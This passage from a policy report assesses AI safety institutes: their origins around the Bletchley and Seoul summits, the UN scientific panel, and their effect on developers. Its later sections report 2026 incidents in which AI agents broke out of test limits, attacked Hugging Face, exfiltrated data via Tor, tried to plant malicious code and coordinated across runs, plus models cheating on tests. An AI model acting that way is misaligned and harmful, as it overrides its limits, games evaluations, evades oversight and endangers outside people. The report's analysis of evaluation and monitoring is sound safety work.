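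Congress then included in its budget for the 2024 financial year money specifically to start the institute, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The institute got publicity from the summit, but it needed domestic support to get staff and money.

Another comparison is Trump's order of June 2026, which asks companies for early access to their most powerful models. No summit had called for it, and Trump's administration was much less interested in international agreements on AI than Biden's. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model was apparently enough to prompt the order.

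But Trump's order also suggests that if the United States had waited for an alarming model, testing might have begun in the security agencies, with less published about it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts officials mostly from security agencies in charge and only requires them to consult NIST. The comparison is imperfect because officials in 2026 could draw on two years of work by the American centre.

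NIST would probably have had a testing programme by 2024 even without the British example and the summit, but it might have had a different name, started more quietly and had less contact with foreign testers.

### The European Union: an office that needed no summit

In 2021, two years before Bletchley, the EU began designing an institution to govern AI, according to Araujo and colleagues. The AI Office opened in early 2024, and its main job is to carry out the AI Act. It needed staff who could assess general-purpose models because the Act places duties on their developers. Brookings reports that lawmakers added these duties in response to newer AI systems, so this part of the office's work also came from European law.

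The EU's AI Office is the clearest example of a body with a legal mandate separate from the summits. It shows that a government could build expertise in testing AI without a summit, though the resulting body could have different powers. The AI Office is a regulator with powers over companies, while the British and American institutes depend on voluntary access.

The summits may still have influenced the office's foreign work. It began technical talks with the American institute in July 2024 and later joined the Network. Some contact was likely anyway, because regulators talk to their foreign counterparts, but without the summits the office would have had fewer institutes to talk to. It might also have been seen only as a regulator rather than as a partner in technical research.

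### Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Singapore

The other governments' decisions are harder to explain, because there is less evidence from the founders. The dates are suggestive:

| Country | Steps | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Institute founded in February 2024 | ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget | Three months after Bletchley |
| South Korea | Announcement by May 2024; opening that November | — | Opened six months after Seoul |
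| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024; opening that November | C$50 million | Funding six weeks before Seoul |
| France | Evaluation centre by autumn 2024; INESIA in January 2025 | — | INESIA one month before Paris |
| Singapore | Centre opened in June 2022; designated an institute on 22 May 2024 | S$50 million from 2022 | Designated during the Seoul summit |

Canada announced the money for its institute six weeks before the Seoul agreement, so the agreement cannot have led to the funding. Bletchley could still have influenced the decision, as could the government's wish to support Canadian AI researchers. The institute opened in November 2024, the month of the Network's first meeting, which suggests that international meetings affected the timetable more than the decision.

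Japan had its own reasons to act. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it had led the Hiroshima Process, an effort by the G7 group of rich democracies to agree on principles for advanced AI. Japan, Canada and Germany welcomed the British institute when it opened, but none of them announced an institute of their own, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Japan announced one within three months. Araujo and colleagues think the process leading up to Bletchley "heavily influenced" all three first-wave institutes, including Japan's.

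The summits put South Korea in direct contact with the British institute. South Korea had agreed to host the next summit, and by February 2024 staff of the British institute had visited Seoul twice to discuss it, according to Hogarth. Hosting gave the government a good reason to announce an institute of its own, and British officials could explain how theirs worked. But South Korea has a large technology industry and might have founded an institute anyway.

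France set up INESIA just before its Paris summit, but INESIA brought together existing bodies, and Araujo and colleagues had listed a French evaluation centre months earlier. The expertise would have existed without a summit. The new name and the coordination are more likely to have come from the summits, though more from Paris than from Bletchley or Seoul.

Singapore is the easiest of the five to assess. Its centre had its funding before any government planned a summit on AI safety, and it gained only a new title at Seoul. But Singapore had agreed earlier, at Bletchley, to work with the British institute on testing, so the summits probably influenced the centre's work on frontier models as well as its title.

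Attending a summit was not enough to make a government found an institute. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, but a year later the lists by Brookings and by Araujo and colleagues together included only eight such bodies. Germany reacted to the British institute by "interestedly taking notice" of it. Governments that founded institutes had reasons others lacked, such as a strong research sector, an AI industry or a summit to host.

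Countries can also copy an institute without any help from a summit. Jade Leung, then the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. The UK would probably have had a testing team even without the Bletchley summit, so some countries might still have copied it, though fewer governments would have heard of it.

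### Earlier plans for a climate panel for AI

No other body had ordered such an assessment when the governments at Bletchley commissioned the Report. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits the UK with proposing the idea at the summit, but the idea of a scientific panel for AI was older.

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD now hosts. The partnership published research, but Velasco and colleagues point out that neither it nor the other established forums dealt specifically with the most advanced systems. Governments were therefore interested in a panel before the summits, but such plans can turn into something quite different.

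In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body on AI. The body recommended an international scientific panel in its final report in September 2024, and governments accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

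The UN process began before the governments at Bletchley had commissioned anything, but its recommendation came four months after Bengio's team published the interim edition. By then, governments knew that a panel of scientists could produce a report on AI that both China and the United States would take part in.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members and must report every year on AI's capabilities, risks and effects, according to L'Express. Bengio is a co-chair. Unlike the Report, the panel does not depend on one national government for its secretariat, and its members come from all five UN regional groups.

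The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The report covers much more than the dangers of frontier AI. Its seven subjects span health, education, agriculture, the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety, as well as AI science and governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities.

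The UN panel also warns that it may be too late to act on a risk once the evidence for it is clear, which is very close to the Report's "evidence dilemma". Bengio had a role in both projects, so the earlier one probably shaped the later one. The UN nevertheless calls its report the first of its kind, and L'Express describes the panel as the first global scientific body devoted to AI. These descriptions are true only if the Report, which had contributors from 30 countries, does not count as global.

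In September 2026 the panel presented a second report, on AI agents, at the UN General Assembly. The report focused on an incident that July in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for the answers, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

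The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it:

1. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. It has the ability to pursue that goal.
3. Its environment allows it to do so.

He argued that all three had occurred together that summer in a real system. The panel did not think stopping the attack proved that people could reliably control agents, because more capable agents may hide their actions better. It asked governments and companies to check the whole system around an AI model as well as the model itself.

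The UN panel's September report appeared about two months after the incident, which weakens a common argument for the Report, that a UN body would be too slow to follow AI. The UN took a long time to set up the panel, but once the panel existed it could publish quickly. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects, much like the updates Bengio's team publishes between editions.

### How much time did the Report gain?

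The interim edition of the Report came out in May 2024, 26 months before the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026. If the UN panel would have published on the same date without the Report, Bletchley gave governments a shared scientific assessment about two years earlier than they would otherwise have had one.

The time gained can be written as:

time gained = T − May 2024

Nobody knows when the first such assessment would have appeared if the summits had never happened. The UN panel published in July 2026, but the Report already existed by then and may have affected the panel's timing.

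If the Report sped up the UN panel, a comparable report would have appeared after July 2026 without the summits, and Bletchley brought it forward by more than two years. There are good reasons to think it did. Bengio's team had shown that experts from many countries could agree on a text, and the UN panel could appoint a co-chair who had already done similar work.

The Report could also have slowed the panel down. A government that received a yearly summary for free had less reason to hurry negotiations at the UN. In that case, the true T is earlier than July 2026, and the Bletchley summit sped things up by less than two years. The 2023 calls for an AI climate panel might also have led a university, a foundation or the OECD to produce a report sooner.

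The form would probably have been different too. The UN panel covers both benefits and harms, while the Report concentrates on risks from general-purpose AI. Without the summits, governments might still have lacked an equally detailed assessment of frontier risks in 2026. The UN panel has also influenced the Report, since Bengio's team left some subjects to the panel in the second edition.

Without the summits, the subject of the assessment might have changed more than the list of countries. Nearly every country is a UN member, so an assessment for the General Assembly reaches many governments that were not at Bletchley. The summit got a smaller group, including China and the United States, to start quickly.

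### The Network and its alternatives

The closest earlier alternative to the Network was the partnership between the British and American institutes. They signed a memorandum in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and Brookings expected other institutes to sign similar ones. The UK and Canada agreed on a partnership the day before the summit opened. With enough such agreements, most of the large institutes could have shared methods without a network.

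However, these agreements are still connected to the summits. Raimondo promised the partnership with the UK in her speech at Bletchley, and the British government announced its cooperation with Singapore the following day. The agreements show that a few institutes may not have needed the Seoul summit to cooperate, but they do not show what would have happened without either summit.

Other forums could in principle have organised joint tests. Brookings lists the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, international standards bodies and the UN. All of them worked on AI, but mostly on principles, regulation or standards. US-EU talks in the Trade and Technology Council had stalled before the 2024 US election. None of these forums brought together the people who run tests on AI models.

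The G7 is the most plausible substitute, because five of the Network's ten members are G7 countries and a sixth, the EU, attends G7 meetings. A G7 working group on AI testing could have included the UK, the United States, Japan, Canada and France. It would have left out Singapore, which has led much of the Network's joint testing, as well as South Korea, Australia and Kenya. The exercise in ten languages would have been much harder without them.

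Governments that test the same models also have a reason to compare results, so a network might have emerged by 2025 or 2026 without the agreement at Seoul. But political leaders had asked for one in 2024, which helped the American government bring ten members together six months later, just before a change of president. The institutes might have found this much harder in 2025.

### The case that the summits mattered little

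A sceptic can point out that nearly everything was under way before the governments met at Bletchley Park. The UK had its taskforce, and developers had promised it access to their models. The White House had an executive order and commitments from companies on testing, the EU was finishing its AI Act, Singapore had its research centre, and the UN had appointed its advisory body. ChatGPT and rapid progress in AI would have kept up the pressure on governments even without the summit.

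On this view, a summit is mostly an occasion for announcements. Ministers hold back news until they have an audience, so institutes appear in groups around the meetings, and observers conclude that the meetings produced them. Most governments that attended did not found an institute, and the American order of 2026 shows that a new model can prompt a government to plan testing without any diplomacy.

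This argument works well for the UK's testing team, the EU's AI Office and Singapore's research centre. It is weaker for the Report, because interest in a panel since 2018 had not produced an assessment of advanced AI. An early plan can also differ from the institution that follows. The British taskforce had money and a name in April 2023, but its job was largely to promote the technology that the institute now tests.

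### The case that the summits mattered much

The opposing case is that the summits turned separate national efforts into a common model. Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits filled a gap left by the G7, the OECD and the UN, none of which focused on the most capable systems, and think they led some countries to give AI governance a higher political priority. No government had an "AI safety institute" before Bletchley, but a year later several had a technical body with that name, a similar job and no regulatory powers.

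Cooperation was easier because the bodies followed a shared model. A British tester could find a counterpart in Tokyo or Singapore with the same tasks. The summits also brought China together with the governments that had the most advanced AI companies, and China then nominated an expert for the Report.

Some supporters of this view are judging their own work. Bengio and Henry de Zoete, now the British institute's director, helped write Velasco's memo. Their involvement gives them first-hand knowledge of the decisions, but also a reason to believe the meetings were worth the effort.

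There is also no good comparison group. The countries most likely to found an institute were the ones the UK invited, so they might have founded one without an invitation. Comparing them with countries that did not attend would mostly show the difference between strong and weak AI industries.

The evidence suggests that governments would have tested AI even without the summits, as the sceptic argues. It also suggests, less firmly, that the summits affected when governments started, what form the institutes took and who worked together, as the supporters argue. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence mostly addresses different questions. Government records could settle some of the remaining questions, such as whether American officials had planned a separate institute before they heard about the British one.

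## What has changed because of these bodies' work?

AI developers have improved some of their safeguards with help from the UK institute, and the British government has acted on the institute's warnings about hacking. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release because of an institute's finding.

The institutes can mostly point to output, such as tests, papers, software and meetings, rather than to changes in what developers or governments do as a result. The amount of output doesn't show how much effect an institute has had, because it could publish fifty papers that nobody uses, or use one private call to persuade a company to fix a dangerous weakness without the public ever hearing about it.

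The British government mostly reports outputs. The 2025–26 annual report from DSIT (2026), the science department that ran the institute until July, lists more than 30 advanced models tested, access agreements with the major developers and the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its account of the year's performance gives no number of weaknesses found or fixed. The department counts the institute's work towards a goal called "technology you can trust", and its only indicator for that goal is the share of adults who report coming across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share would hardly change if every AI model became twice as hard to misuse, so it is a poor measure of what the institute achieves with its £240 million from the current four-year research budget.

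### From access to a release decision

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it, and a test has to find something before a developer can fix it. The public evidence is strongest for the early steps:

| Step | What has to happen | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A developer lets the institute use a model | More than 30 models tested in the UK | Strong |
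| Test | Testers measure an ability or attack a safeguard | Published scores and methods for some models | Strong for those models |
| Finding | Testers discover a weakness or a dangerous ability | Weaknesses in every system the UK institute tested | Fairly strong |
| Fix | The developer repairs the weakness | General accounts from developers and government | Medium |
| Release decision | The developer delays, limits or cancels a release | No case tied to an institute's finding | Weak |

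A failure at any step can stop the process. If each of the first four steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of attempts would end in a fix (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Formal access to AI companies' models had broadened by 2026. In May the American centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House later had the announcement taken down, so it is hard to tell how much testing followed.

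An institute's tests are harder to check when it doesn't name the models. In a profile of the British institute, Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations, though the institute has published several more in 2026. Models can also cheat on the tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute said in July that no model had yet cheated without being caught by the manual review behind its published results. But it warned that manual review and automated monitoring might not keep up with more capable models.

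Findings are difficult to count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI Security Institute with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" in frontier models before release. The institute reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise with the security company Grey Swan. Raconteur appears to describe the same 62,000 as harmful behaviours, which testers produced in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. Thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, so developers did not necessarily have 62,000 separate faults to repair.

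A developer may also need to see an attack succeed before it takes a weakness seriously. CyberScoop describes weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks online for users. OpenAI's engineers first thought existing protections made these weaknesses "useless" to an attacker. Researchers then combined the weaknesses with a known technique for hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts.

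### Changes to safeguards

The clearest example of these bodies affecting a developer comes from 2025. Between May and August, OpenAI worked with the British institute to test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to CyberScoop. They focused on biological misuse, including how to stop the models from giving step-by-step instructions. OpenAI released both systems that summer, so some of this work happened early enough for changes to protect the first users.

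Anthropic has a similar arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes both collaborations as voluntary and says the institute's specialists look for weaknesses and help strengthen safeguards. The two companies published their own accounts at the same time. When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, Narayan said that working with developers meant finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used", according to the UK government.

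These accounts support one another, but they all come from people with an interest in the partnership's success. A company wants customers to know that government experts have examined its product, and a minister wants to show that public money has made models safer. Neither has much reason to publicise a weakness left unfixed at release. The best evidence of a fix would be a repeat test in which the same attack failed, along with the dates of both tests and the release.

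The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to break the safeguards of one model as those of a model released six months earlier, which is consistent with such fixes. But developers also employ their own attackers and build new filters for their own reasons. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice without comparing these models with a similar one that the institute had not tested.

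Changes are even harder to trace to the American centre's recent work, because it stopped publishing most of its assessments in June 2026. Since then, outsiders who notice a better safeguard in an American model have had little chance of finding out whether the centre contributed to it.

### Changes in government

The British government has acted on the institute's results more visibly than the developers have. In April 2026, for example, ministers wrote to businesses about AI-assisted hacking.

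Government departments then used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that officials met every week to scan public code from nine departments. They found more than 400 vulnerabilities and patched hundreds. These were faults in ordinary government software, not the weaknesses that the institute finds in AI safeguards.

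The institute deserves part of the credit for the exercise. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cites the institute's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. But officials ran the exercise partly because such evaluations could not show whether a model would help with real government code. Even without the institute's tests, news of Mythos and GPT-5.5 might have prompted a similar exercise, though perhaps a less urgent one.

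### Release decisions in June 2026

The American government did affect two releases in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a directive from the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, calls the directive an export control order and reports that the models' hacking abilities had alarmed people in Washington and on Wall Street.

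The White House also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". A White House official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But a company that has just seen the government restrict a competitor may find such a request hard to refuse.

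An institute's test could have contributed to either decision. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department and had testing agreements with both companies. The British institute had published its results for Mythos Preview in April. But the press accounts attribute the decisions to the models' general capabilities and mention no test by either institute. A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The White House could have learned this from OpenAI, which was already discussing the release with officials when Anthropic withdrew its models.

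The British evidence is no stronger. The UK government says that the AI Security Institute's findings help companies take risks into account when they decide how to deploy a model. This is plausible, but the public record of GPT-6 Astra shows only a test before release and then a launch. The institute published its finding about Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI saw the results earlier and added protections, or decided that its existing ones were enough.

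### Agents on real systems, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations and people while developers and the British institute were testing them. Evaluators are supposed to discover this kind of behaviour safely, so the incidents are a hard test of the institutes' value.

Britain's AI Security Institute caught the incident in its own laboratory, but only after several days. Its *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to between 25 and 28 July. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had stopped the runs and isolated the machines within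 about an hour.

They then searched all 122 runs with software and by hand:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the test in about 21 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 3 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent running on Mythos 5. An agent had also left messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to cooperate with others on the same task. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

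Mistakes by the testers contributed. Some faulty prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. In other runs, an agent misbehaved despite correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outside targets, because it had not seen a clear need for such instructions with earlier models. It acknowledged it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

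The security team found the problem through general monitoring because the institute had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. By then one agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was harmful opened it in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented harm and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

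Other organisations uncovered the incidents at the companies, and neither the British institute nor the American centre has been publicly credited with detecting the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation on 26 August, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored, whereas earlier accounts suggested that they wanted the answers. Redwood, another AI safety group, published its own investigation the same day.

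The institutes had a larger role after the incidents. The British institute told GitHub what its agents had done, helped remove what they had left behind and began to audit its past evaluations. It is adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. In October it published an inquiry into the conduct of Mythos 5. The American centre has advised developers on preparing for such incidents.

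The institute's work has therefore had a documented effect on its own practice, and other evaluators can learn from its mistakes. There is less evidence that this work changed Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The institute said it was investigating the incident with both companies, but it did not announce a resulting change to either model.

### Access without legal force

The most obvious objection to the institutes is that developers can refuse them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in their personal capacity, judge the British institute to have been "highly effective", citing the weaknesses it has found, the adoption of its software and its success in hiring experts for less than companies pay. But they argue that after the dispute of autumn 2026, the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

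Their evidence mainly shows that the institute is competent. Good staff and widely used software make it more likely that the institute has affected developers, but do not prove that it has.

Voluntary access has worked for the British institute with many models, and in return developers get free advice from specialists who have also tested their competitors' models. Cooperative developers can also give testers more access than a law could easily secure. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, let the institute switch off their cyber filters because they regarded it as a trusted partner.

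This supports using voluntary access but not depending on it. A developer has the most to lose from a bad result when its model is most dangerous, so it may be least willing to share the model then. A legal power to require access, reserved for such cases, could supplement voluntary work.

### Friendship with developers

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass them. The British institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It might delay an unwelcome result, describe it gently or leave out the name of the model. If results don't name the models, a hospital or bank choosing between the companies' products cannot tell which has the weaker safeguards.

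The institute has published results that were awkward for its partners, which it probably would not have done if it simply protected them. It named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the unsanctioned actions in its laboratory, and it published its finding about Astra's attacks in simulations.

Readers cannot tell from the published record what the institute chose to leave out. A stronger safeguard would be for the institute to agree with developers before a test on what it will publish and when, with exceptions for details that could help an attacker. It would then have less room to soften a result, and companies would have less reason to take publication personally.

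### Testing as a stamp of approval

A developer can gain from a test even if the result is bad, because it can tell customers that government experts examined its model, and many will assume that the model passed. Customers are more likely to be misled when the result is secret. According to CBS News, Altman called the American review of Astra "productive" and told Axios that working closely with safety institutes would become more important. "Productive" could describe a review that found nothing or one that found serious problems which OpenAI then fixed.

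Such claims are difficult to check because the American framework is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a wider tendency to treat access to AI as a security matter, exempt from the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight.

Officials can reply that their tests do not license models for release. The White House says it does not approve releases, and the British institute has no power to do so. The British institute also publishes the limits of some of its tests, such as the lack of defenders in its simulated networks, so readers can see that a low score would not prove a model safe. This reply is weaker for the American reviews, because customers cannot read warnings that the government keeps secret.

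### Could private evaluators do the same work?

Private organisations already do much of what the institutes do. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and explained agents' behaviour in detail, and the British institute planned to have METR review the institute's own July incident. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention Apollo Research and Faculty AI, and say the institute faces growing competition from American non-profits and other public bodies. If these groups can test models as well as a government can, taxpayers might get better value from paying them for particular tests.

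But private evaluators also need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and some depend on developers for income. AI companies have discussed auditing one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. They have the expertise, but each would have to show its secrets to a competitor, and a company that audited a competitor harshly could expect the same in return.

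*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends common terms for three levels of access to AI models. With black-box access, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its inner workings, and grey-box access falls in between. Common terms would let a buyer see whether two evaluators had the same chance of finding a problem. The paper also argues that security concerns should not block tests that are critical for safety.

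A government institute could still combine its results with secret intelligence about attackers, and warn ministers without first finding a customer to pay for the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using these advantages to build up the private market. The institute would help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK's accreditation service would certify firms that met them. Private firms could then take on more routine tests, while the institute kept enough expertise to judge their work and investigate threats that no company would pay to examine.
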